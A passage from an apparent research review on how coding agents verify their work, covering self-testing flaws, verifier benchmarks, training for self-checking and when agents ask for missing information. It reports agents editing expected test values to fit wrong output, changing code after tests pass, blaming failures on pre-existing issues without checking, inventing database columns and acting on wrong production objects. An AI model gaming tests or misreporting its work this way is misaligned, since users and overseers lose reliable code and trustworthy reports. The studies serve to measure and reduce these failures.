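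The two models differed even more in repair. When its checks exposed a real error, GPT-5.5 ended with a correct solution 75.5% of the time, compared with 23.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. Across the ten models, the correlation between this repair rate and final accuracy is 0.98. This doesn't show that better repair alone would improve accuracy as much, since a more capable model will both repair more errors and solve more tasks.

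### Tests that share the agent's mistakes

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied what was wrong with agents' checks. Their agents wrote programs for finite element analysis, which calculates how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. The agents could run and revise their code before submitting it. Language models then assigned one or more weaknesses to each of the 249 incorrect submissions.

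| Weakness | Share of wrong submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests omitted important cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested only a perfect cube, and its program failed on a distorted shape |
| Tests covered only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix as a sign that the whole calculation was right |
| Tests shared an error or unproven assumption with the code | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in the same way in both |
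| Agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| Agent changed the code after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna altered a formula after its tests had passed |
| Tests tolerated large errors | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring, so an answer of zero would pass |

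These shares describe only failures. Agents may have tested many of their successful programs just as narrowly, so the table doesn't show how much each weakness raises the risk of failure. The three judging models gave identical labels in only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model settled the others.

The third weakness is that an agent's tests can share the mistaken assumptions behind its code, and this is the hardest weakness to fix with more effort. An agent that wrongly assumes every date puts the day first will write code on that assumption, then write tests that expect the same thing. Adding more of these tests won't expose the mistake.

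One remedy is to have a different model write the tests. Hamdi and colleagues paired GPT-6 Astra as the programmer with Claude Fable 5.1 as the tester. The tester read the task description but never the source code, kept its tests from one version of the program to the next, and decided when to submit. They estimated that the pair would succeed on three attempts in a row 88.8% of the time, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each wrote the program alone in one response. The pair could also run and revise the code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a separate tester.

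Writing good tests is a different skill from writing good programs. Without running any code, Fable wrote a correct program in 87.1% of trials, more than any of the other 14 models. But only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs only 54.1% of the time, yet 74.3% of its tests did both.

### Tests that only confirm

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write an automated judge for a task, a program that must accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. Across 19 models, these judges rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. The judges were too strict, whereas the terminal agents' checks were mostly too lenient.

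The same habit could produce both faults. In one task, an agent had to judge repairs to Django, a web framework. Its judge wrongly rejected repairs that edited a particular kind of file. The agent tested the judge with a repair of its own in a different file, and the judge accepted it. Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing, because the agent tries only examples that fit its assumptions. Such examples let errors through when an agent tests its own solution, and the same assumptions lead it to reject correct solutions when it judges other people's work.

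Yin and colleagues traced unjustified rules in 16 judges selected for study, so the cases show how the failure happens but not how common it is. In eight cases, the agent never saw its judge accept a complete solution. Some of these agents had used up their allowed program runs. All eight agents acknowledged in their final response that this part of the testing was incomplete, which would at least warn anyone who read it.

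### When the last test passes

A pass may be even weaker evidence at the end of a task than it was for the first solution. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten coding agents 73 software features to build in stages. Each stage extended the agent's own earlier code and was graded by hidden tests, whose results the agent did not see.

The agents finished 73.8% of stages with a passing test of their own. Of these stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. The difference is probably small because agents keep working until their own tests pass. By then they have fixed whatever those tests could expose, so almost any finished stage will pass the agent's own tests, whether or not the work is correct.

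Broader tests helped somewhat. When agents tested every stated requirement, 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% when they tested only some. But a test can cover the right requirement and still check for the wrong result. Wang and colleagues examined 60 FEATUREARC stages where the agent had tested every requirement and the code passed its tests but failed the hidden ones, with no failure in the previous stage. In 34 of them, the written specifications explicitly stated the first expected behavior that the code got wrong. In another 12 that behavior followed from the specifications, and in 14 it followed from the existing code, so the agent could have known it in all 60.

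Agents also explained away failures. In 367 stages, the agent's last test failed, and in 321 of those it said the failure was unrelated to its work or existed before it started. In only 23 of the 321 did it check this by running the same test on the code it started from. In the rest, it stated the explanation as fact without that check. Some of these unchecked explanations may have been true, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests.

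### Building on an unnoticed mistake

A wrong report of success does more harm when the next task depends on that work. In Wang and colleagues' FEATUREARC experiment, agents passed the hidden tests for a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a successful stage and 22.6% after a failed one. The gap was nearly as large between agents on the same stage of the same feature, so differences in difficulty between features seem to explain little of it. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

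*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, Amazon, 2026) studied longer sequences by turning the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. Agents handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left by the previous one. They declared a request done once their own tests passed, although those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. For all but one model, the most common cause of failure was breaking something the request hadn't mentioned, as the date-parser agent did for the American office.

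On average, the ten agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. That drop alone isn't evidence that mistakes spread. If each request had an independent 95% chance of success, all 20 would succeed only 36% of the time, and the 51% includes chains whose early mistakes the agent later repaired. A better test is to give an agent the same request on different versions of the code. Agents failed a request 9 to 19 percentage points more often when it built on an unnoticed mistake than when they started from the developers' own code. Starting from agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests raised the failure rate by only one point on average, so the extra failures came from the undetected mistakes rather than from building on an agent's code.

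Cuadron and Gupta then tried a minimal correction. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. The message came from the hidden tests, but a user who saw a feature break could send the same one. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten models, and for three of them it could have been due to chance. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message didn't help, so the agents could repair some of their mistakes but needed to be told that something was wrong.

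Like any outcome grade, this bare message left the agent to guess what was wrong. The repair attempts also broke things that had worked, raising the share of chains with such a break by 3 to 9 points. With two of the models, Cuadron and Gupta repeated the message after every failed repair. The share of mistakes repaired rose from 30% after one round to between 54% and 59% after eight, with little improvement after the fourth. Telling the agent once which tests had failed repaired as many mistakes as about three rounds of telling it only that the work was wrong.

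Occasional false alarms did little damage. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly told agents that correct work had failed, about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left the work correct. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most two points. A person who suspects a problem can therefore say so without being certain, though only the model can benefit from that. They also found that models reviewing finished code were right just 53% of the time.

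### What the scaffold contributes

All ten terminal agents almost always checked their first solutions, but they all used the same scaffold, Terminus-2, which has the model write an analysis, a plan and commands at each turn. Luo and colleagues point out that the scaffold's basic instructions never tell the model to test its work, so they see the checking as largely the model's own tendency. The rate of checking could still be different with another scaffold.

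Another experiment found much larger differences between models. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026), six models built a small task management system in 90 trials at Siemens. All six could run commands in the same scaffold, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried out the finished program in all of its trials, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never did.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Luo and colleagues count any active look at the result, while Canedo counts only running the program as a whole, so an agent that only confirmed a file exists could score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Some of Canedo's weaker models also got stuck fixing compilation errors or stopped early, and may never have had a working program to run. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an older model. Small size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3.5-9B checked 99.6%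 of its first solutions.

A scaffold can require an agent to check its work before submitting. Hamdi and colleagues built one that rejected a submission unless the agent had run some code and the latest run had ended without an error. But it didn't compare the code that ran with the code the agent submitted. Of the 15 wrong submissions where the agent had changed its program after the last test, 14 came from this scaffold. Submitting the tested version unchanged would prevent this problem, but it wouldn't help when the test's expected answer is wrong.

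Changing the scaffold has no consistent effect on the quality of checking. Among the automated judges in VerifierBench, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 12.2 points higher in Claude Code than in a common scaffold, on a scale where giving the same answer every time scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.6 points lower in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than in the common one. Yin and colleagues caution that the scaffolds also differed in their prompts and reasoning settings. Cuadron and Gupta ran four models in three other scaffolds. The models completed no more chains than before, often completed fewer, and failed at largely the same requests.

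## Can agents be trained to check their own work?

A scaffold can make an agent check its work before submitting, but it can't ensure that the agent checks well. Researchers have tried to train models to do this instead, starting with reasoning problems that need no tools. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to review their own answers without outside feedback. Accuracy often fell because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

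Two later results suggested that reinforcement learning could change this. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had a model attempt each problem twice and gave it a bonus when the second attempt fixed the first. Without the bonus, a model can earn full reward by giving its best answer first and then changing nothing. Their method, SCoRe, improved self-correction in mathematics and programming. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reported that a model rewarded mainly for right final answers began to stop and re-examine its reasoning, although DeepSeek had given it no demonstrations of this. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, cite later analyses describing most of these pauses as "fake verification" because they look like checks but have little effect on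 the answer.

Not every model learns to check its work. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two small models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more. Before this training, Qwen already sometimes checked its intermediate results and backtracked, while Llama rarely did. After fine-tuning on examples of these behaviors, Llama kept up with Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. This fits the way grades change a policy, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen checking that the model sometimes does.

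### Does rewarding right answers teach checking?

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares nine versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all of which had the same supervised fine-tuning. Five were then each trained by reinforcement learning on one kind of task, and another was trained on all five kinds together. Two more combine the five specialists, either by merging their weights or by distillation. The rewards came from automatic checks, not from people.

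Each version then judged its own attempts at problems from four benchmarks, given only its final answer in one test and its full reasoning in the other.

| Training after fine-tuning | Judging the final answer | Judging the full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Coding | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Science | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Following instructions | 77.4 | 79.0 |
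| Agent tasks with workplace tools | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| All five together | 73.9 | 58.1 |
| Specialists, merged weights | 80.6 | 82.3 |
| Specialists, distilled | 78.9 | 81.0 |

Versions that solved more problems were better at judging final answers (a correlation of 0.63) and worse at judging full reasoning (−0.53). Part of the positive correlation may arise because each version judged its own attempts, so one that approved everything would score higher if it solved more problems. The negative correlation depends heavily on two versions, the one trained on agent tasks and the one trained on everything. Without them, the published scores give a correlation of only about −0.2.

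The version trained on all five kinds of task solved problems about as well as the merged specialists, yet its score for judging full reasoning fell to 58.1. The largest drop was on instruction following, where it scored 27.5. The paper's explanation is that the judge approves a plan stated in the reasoning, such as writing exactly three bullet points, without noticing that the output didn't follow it. But this version followed about 94% of the instructions correctly. If the score is the share of right judgements, approving everything would have earned about 94, so the low score must come mostly from rejecting good work.

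Training on agent tasks had the opposite effect and made the model better at judging full reasoning on all four benchmarks, even though none of them involved tools. *To Mix or To Merge* suggests that an agent learns to monitor its own steps because it has to keep evaluating the results its tools return. The experiment has only one agent-trained model and doesn't test that explanation.

### Does practice at checking improve solving?

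Chen and colleagues trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. They rewarded one copy only for solving problems and the other only for judging correctly whether one of its own solutions was right. A program compared the final answers with reference answers, so no person labelled anything.

The team gave the second copy equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. A weak model's solutions are usually wrong, so the second copy could otherwise have earned most of the reward by rejecting everything. The team also dropped problems that the model never solved.

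| Model | Practice | Judging another model's solutions | Solving, average of six benchmarks | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 45.6% | – | – |
| 1.5B | Solving | 46.0% | 20.2% | 1,604 |
| 1.5B | Checking | 62.3% | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| 3B | None | 59.8% | – | – |
| 3B | Solving | 55.2% | 28.5% | 3,273 |
| 3B | Checking | 65.7% | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| 7B | None | 64.5% | – | – |
| 7B | Solving | 68.8% | 38.9% | 4,458 |
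| 7B | Checking | 69.5% | 38.4% | 1,152 |

Practice at solving problems barely improved the smallest model's judgement and made the 3B model's worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that skill at solving doesn't carry over to checking, but solving practice improved the 7B model's judgement by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained from checking practice.

Training models to check answers made them about as good at solving problems as training them to solve did, and their answers were much shorter. This may be because a model often has to solve a problem again to judge an answer, so rewarding correct judgements also rewards correct solving. The comparison may overstate the benefit of checking, though, because training to solve helped the smallest model only a little. When the team took the most common answer from 32 attempts, the 1.5B model scored 52.2% on MATH500 before training,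 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to check.

A further test measured whether models could recover from earlier mistakes, which is closer to what an agent needs. GPT-4.1 rewrote the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems to include mistakes, and the models had to continue from there. The model trained on checking recovered significantly more often than both the untrained model and the one trained on solving.

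Chen and colleagues then alternated between the two kinds of practice. Compared with practice at solving only, this raised average solving scores by 2.5 points for the 1.5B model, 0.9 for the 3B and 1.4 for the 7B. Rewarding both within the same training step worked less well and lowered the 7B model's score by 1.7 points. These experiments cover only mathematics and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

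*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a similar method used on a much larger agent, a 560-billion-parameter model trained for search, coding and tool use. When progress stalls, training switches to a phase in which the model judges its own trajectories. The team reports faster learning and better performance but gives no figures for this phase alone. Some of Chen's co-authors also work at Meituan, so this isn't independent confirmation.

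### Rewarding an honest verdict

A model can also learn to solve a problem and check its solution in the same attempt. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a solution followed by a verdict on it. The aim is to correct a known side effect of outcome rewards, that models often declare their own wrong solutions right. A right solution earns 1 with a right verdict and 0.5 with a wrong one. A wrong solution earns 0.25 if the model admits it is wrong and 0 otherwise. Producing the solution and verdict in one pass took 51% to 71% of the training time of earlier methods, which ran the check separately.

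These numbers still favour some overconfidence. Suppose the model thinks its solution has a probability p of being right. The expected rewards for its two possible verdicts are:

$$\text{"right"}: \; p \qquad\qquad \text{"wrong"}: \; 0.5\,p + 0.25\,(1-p)$$

The verdict "right" gets a higher average reward whenever the solution's chance of being correct is above one third. A model that estimates this chance at 40% therefore gets more reward on average by declaring the solution right, even though that estimate means the solution is probably wrong.

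Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, avoid this by adding separate rewards for the work and for the verdict. They also deal with a harder kind of task. A mathematical proof has no final answer for a program to compare, so training needs a judge that can find faults without a model solution. DeepSeek built the system in stages:

1. The team collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, and a DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0.
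2. A judge model learned by reinforcement to list a proof's faults and then score it. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s the experts' score.
3. This judge could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Experts therefore also scored the judge's written analyses, and a second judge learned from those scores to check whether the faults were real and justified the verdict. Training then multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's score for its analysis.
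4. A prover model learned to write a proof followed by its own assessment, in the same form as the judge's. Before this stage, it tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the judge easily found flaws.

The prover's reward is:

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\left(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z\right), \qquad R_Z = \left(1 - |s' - s|\right) R_{\text{meta}}$$

R_Y (s in the second formula) is the first judge's score for the proof, and s′ is the score the prover gives its own proof. R_meta is the second judge's score for the prover's written assessment. R_format is 1 if the text follows the required form and 0 if it doesn't. The table assumes R_format and R_meta are both 1.

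| Judge's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover's assessment of its own proof doesn't affect the 0.76 of the reward that depends on the proof's quality, so the prover gains nothing by calling a flawed proof correct. If a proof can only be perfect or worthless, the prover does best by reporting whichever it estimates is more likely. Admitting a fatal flaw earns 0.24, but repairing it before finishing earns 1, so the reward favors fixing mistakes much more strongly than admitting them.

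The second judge seems to have made the first judge's analyses more honest. The average score it gave them rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first judge's proof scores remained as accurate as before. But the first judge was trained to raise the second judge's scores, so the increase may overstate the improvement.

As the prover improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the judge needed new scored proofs to keep up. At first, experts scored these with the help of several analyses from the judge. The team then automated the scoring. The judge analyses each proof many times, and the second judge votes on whether each reported fault is real. If the vote confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If the vote confirms no faults, the proof gets 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

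In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues say quality checks showed good agreement with experts. The remaining danger is that both judges may consistently miss some kind of fault. The procedure would then label proofs with that fault as perfect and train the next judge on those labels.

Experts graded the final results. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. This took a great deal of computation, because for each problem the system started with 64 proofs, analysed each of them 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

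A smaller test shows more directly what the prover gained from checking itself. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad, the prover revised each proof until it gave itself a perfect score or had made eight attempts. Average scores rose with the number of attempts allowed, and the proofs the prover rated highest did much better than average. But these scores came from the judge whose standards the prover had learned to meet. The prover also works without tools, so it can't run a program to test its reasoning as a coding agent can.

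### Learning to check from a teacher

A demonstration of checking is most useful if it deals with the kind of mistakes the learner makes. An agent that copies a stronger model's whole trajectory sees that model check its own, usually better, work. Luo and colleagues, who measured how often terminal agents detect and repair their errors, propose a different arrangement called Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD):

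1. The student works on a task until it has produced its first complete solution, right or wrong.
2. A stronger teacher takes over with the same history and the same files. A temporary instruction tells it to check the solution, repair any defect and check again.
3. The official test grades the result, and the team keeps only trajectories that end in success.
4. The team removes the temporary instruction and trains the student on the teacher's part alone.

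Training applies the behaviour-cloning loss only from the teacher's first action onward. The student's own actions remain in the history, but training doesn't make them more likely. As in DAgger, the teacher's demonstrations start from situations that the student reached by itself. When the student's solution is already right, the student learns how the teacher confirms this and stops.

Luo and colleagues used GLM-5.2 as the teacher and three Qwen3.5 models as students. For comparison, they trained other copies of the students on GLM-5.2's complete trajectories for the same tasks, about 7,500 in each set. No person gave feedback. The table shows the share of tasks each student completed, averaged over three runs.

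| Student | Training | TerminalBench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | None | 26.6% | 62.0% |
| 9B | Whole teacher trajectories | 27.7% | 36.1% |
| 9B | SCVD | 36.3% | 59.8% |
| 27B | None | 46.4% | 70.5% |
| 27B | Whole teacher trajectories | 55.1% | 64.1% |
| 27B | SCVD | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| 35B | None | 38.2% | 65.7% |
| 35B | Whole teacher trajectories | 45.3% | 53.5% |
| 35B | SCVD | 49.8% | 70.0% |

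On terminal tasks, students trained with SCVD scored 9.7 to 16.9 points higher than untrained students and 4.5 to 8.6 points higher than students trained to imitate whole trajectories. All the training tasks were terminal tasks, so SWE-bench Verified measures the effect on other skills. Imitating whole trajectories damaged those skills badly, with the smallest student losing 26 points, while the change with SCVD ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 4.3.

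Better checking explains only part of the improvement. Luo and colleagues replayed the trajectories and measured the accuracy of the first solution separately from the net gain after it. On average, SCVD raised first-solution accuracy by 5.5 points and the later gain by 7.2 points. The improvement in first solutions is surprising because no student action before the handover counted in the training. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to check and repair may also influence earlier decisions. The teacher's repairs also demonstrate good programming, so the students may simply have become better programmers.

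Similarly, about 4 points of SCVD's average 7.1-point lead over whole-trajectory imitation came from better first solutions, and about 3 came from the stage after the first solution.

Luo and colleagues tested whether it matters whose mistakes the teacher corrects by training the 9B student on four sets of trajectories, each with the first part written by a different model. The student scored 33.3% when it had written that part itself, 31.5% and 31.8% when one of the other two students had, and 29.2% when the teacher had. The student therefore scored 4.1 points higher with its own first parts than with the teacher's solutions, but the differences due to which student wrote the first part are small compared with the variation between runs.

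The trained agents took 12% to 36% fewer turns than before training but wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text, so they thought more between commands. The total cost per task still fell, slightly in some cases and substantially in others, because with fewer turns the model reprocessed its growing history fewer times.

### Asking for a review

A developer could skip the training and tell the agent to check its work again. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, using Qwen3-Coder-30B on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. After submitting a patch, the agent made up to three further passes in which it read the code, ran tests and revised its work. It got no feedback from the hidden tests.

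The reviewing agent solved 36.8% of the problems, compared with 37.8% for an agent that made a single attempt, and it took 4.6 times as many steps. The one-point difference amounts to five problems and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that reviewing helped. Between 78% and 85% of the review passes changed no code. Over all its passes, the agent edited an average of 1.1 places per problem, so it usually didn't correct a wrong first guess about where the bug was.

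This result isn't directly comparable with the gains from SCVD because the models and tasks differ. The review also began only after the agent had finished, and an instruction to check again can prompt the agent to repeat its tests without helping it decide what to test.

A scaffold can require better evidence that a patch works. In another experiment by Mohsin and colleagues, the agent wrote a test to reproduce the bug, and the scaffold ran it on the code with and without the patch. If the test passed both times, it had not exercised the bug, so the scaffold gave the patch no credit. A search guided by this comparison solved 52.8% of the problems, while the same search without it solved 47.4%. Taking eight separate samples solved 46.8% and used about twice as many steps as the guided search. Even with an untrained model, this stricter check helped much more than a general request to review.

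Mohsin and colleagues also trained the agent to write more demanding tests itself. They first fine-tuned it on past trajectories, giving more weight to successful ones. Then, during reinforcement learning, the agent wrote both a patch and a test for each problem. A program and a separate model made faulty versions of the patch, and the benchmark's own tests confirmed that these were wrong. The agent earned reward for the share of faulty versions its test caught, with a bonus for catching them all. It lost reward if the test accepted a wrong patch or rejected a right one.

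A faulty version of the date parser might read American dates in the wrong order. The agent's test with 25/12/2026 would pass on that version and earn no reward, whereas a test with an American date would catch the fault.

A correct patch earned 3 points and all other rewards together earned at most 2.6, so that good tests could not make up for a bad patch. The last training method in the table gives extra credit to the individual checks within a test that caught a faulty version. All results come from 270 problems held out of training.

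| Training | Problems solved at first attempt | Share of accepted patches that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Then reward for correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Then reward for patches and tests | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Then credit for individual checks as well | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Training that rewarded only correct patches made the agent better at programming but hardly made its tests more reliable by this measure. On a fixed collection of patches, the tests did improve somewhat, rejecting 78% of the wrong ones, up from 73%. With the full training, they rejected 87% and also accepted more of the right ones. Before reinforcement learning, the median test contained no explicit checks of results, so it could fail only if the program crashed. Afterwards, it contained 11 such checks.

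Another experiment measures the benefits of better checking and better programming separately. The original agent solved 31.9% of the problems. Using the trained version's tests to select among the original agent's patches raised this to 36.5%. Using the original agent's tests to select among the trained version's patches gave 38.5%, and using the trained version for both patches and tests gave 43.0%.

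The trained agent is worse at catching unfamiliar mistakes. Its tests caught 91% of faulty versions of the code made by the methods used in training, but only 74% of wrong patches that other systems wrote while trying to fix the bug.

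## Do agents seek the information they lack?

An agent can only test for mistakes it knows to look for. The date-parser agent had to learn that an American office uses the parser before it could write a test with an American date. It could find this out by searching the code or asking the engineer. Searching takes little effort when the answer is in the files, but a question takes up someone's time, so the agent has to judge whether the answer is worth the interruption.

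### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask when a guess costs more on average than the question does:

$$P(\text{wrong guess}) \times \text{cost of an error} \;>\; \text{cost of the question}$$

Suppose the agent's best guess has a 60% chance of being right, and it loses 10 points for an error and 1 point for asking a question. Guessing loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 points on average, so the agent should ask. It should guess only if it is more than 90% sure. If an error would wipe a production database and lose 1,000 points, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.9% sure.

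The rule assumes that the reply answers the question. If the engineer knows the answer only half the time, asking saves 2 on average instead of 4, which still makes it worthwhile. The burden of asking also varies. Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) point out in *LHAW* that it includes the delay to the work and the effort of switching attention.

Judging questions one at a time can go wrong when a task is missing several facts. Suppose four facts are missing, the agent would guess each correctly 60% of the time, and one wrong guess ruins the job and carries a penalty of 10.

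| Questions asked | Chance that a remaining guess is wrong | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 8.7 |
| 1 | 78% | 8.8 |
| 2 | 64% | 8.4 |
| 3 | 40% | 7.0 |
| 4 | 0% | 4.0 |

Asking only the first question isn't worthwhile, because the agent still has to guess the other three answers, and those guesses will probably ruin the job anyway. Yet asking all four questions leads to less than half the total loss of asking none. An agent that learns from outcome grades has the same problem, because one good question rarely changes the grade.

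### HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice such gaps. The researchers, who work at the training-data company Scale, adapted 150 programming tasks and 150 tasks in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Human annotators put three to five gaps into each task, 1,131 in all. About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, as when a question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", and 22% are contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

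The annotators rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing or searching. The database port from the earlier example would not qualify, because 5432 is a common default and the configuration file gives the right number. Without help, the reference models could solve at most 5% of the tasks.

Most gaps become apparent only during the work. In the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it saw only the task description.

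In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a program plays the human. Under its instructions, which mention a knowledgeable human collaborator, the agent should ask about anything it can't resolve from its environment. The agent sends each question to a tool, where a Llama 3.3 70B model compares it with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing fact. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and one question can fill at most one gap.

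The main measure, Ask-F1, combines two rates:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant questions}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{gaps asked about}}{\text{all gaps}}$$

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a task has five gaps and the agent asks five questions, four of which each fill a different gap, then precision, recall and Ask-F1 are all 80%. If it needs 50 questions to fill the same four gaps, precision falls to 8% and Ask-F1 to 14.5%. The measure discourages asking too few questions or too many, but it gives every gap the same weight, regardless of how much harm a wrong guess would do.

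The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the missing facts supplied and then with only the option to ask for them.

| Tasks | Model | All facts supplied | Had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| SQL | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
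| SQL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| SQL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Programming | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Programming | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Programming | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

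Claude Opus 4.6's score on SQL tasks fell from 90.7% to 39.3% once it had to decide when to ask for missing information. Opus asked about most of the gaps, but much of the drop follows from the rule that one unfilled gap fails the task. If it found each gap independently 61% of the time, it would find all four in a single attempt about 14% of the time, and in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to its actual score. GPT-5.3-Codex asked too few questions, roughly one per SQL task, and missed six gaps in seven.

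Trinh and colleagues think that agents do worse in programming because general engineering practice offers a plausible default for almost everything, so agents don't recognize when information is missing. In their records of failed SQL attempts, agents invented what they needed. For a request that mentioned "stable economic conditions", GPT-5.4 used a column called economic_resilience, even though it had read notes stating that this column did not exist in the production database.

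Claude didn't always ask a question when it noticed a problem, either. A language model that sorted the failures by type classed 20 of Claude's SQL failures as pursuing the wrong goal or fabricating something. In 8 of those, Claude could have asked a question but submitted its answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong.

Newer models do much better. In the same paper, GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the programming tasks and 27% of the SQL tasks, compared with 1% and 17% for GPT-5.4. In October 2026, Scale Labs ranked Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.67, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.32. The ranking doesn't label these scores, but its earlier scores matched the percentage of tasks solved across both domains. If the new ones do too, 79.67 means 239 of 300 tasks, which probably include the 200 that Scale has published and that developers could have used in training.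 Even so, the weak results of early 2026 no longer describe the best models.

### When a guess can do damage

In HiL-Bench, a wrong guess only makes the task fail. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies guesses that change running systems. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 DevOps (software release and operation) tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. Each task has 32 versions of the instruction, which differ in how clearly they state the action, how exactly they identify the object to act on, and whether that object is contained or is shared or in production. The files and the right action stay the same across versions, and a program identifies what the agent changed by comparing the system before and after.

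The agents ran without asking permission for each command. The table pools results from five combinations of model and scaffold. The last two columns cover only the runs in which the agent acted.

| Instruction | Agent acted | Did the right thing and nothing more | Acted on a wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target fully named | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% |
| Target at its vaguest | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% |
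| Contained system | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| Shared or production system | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% |

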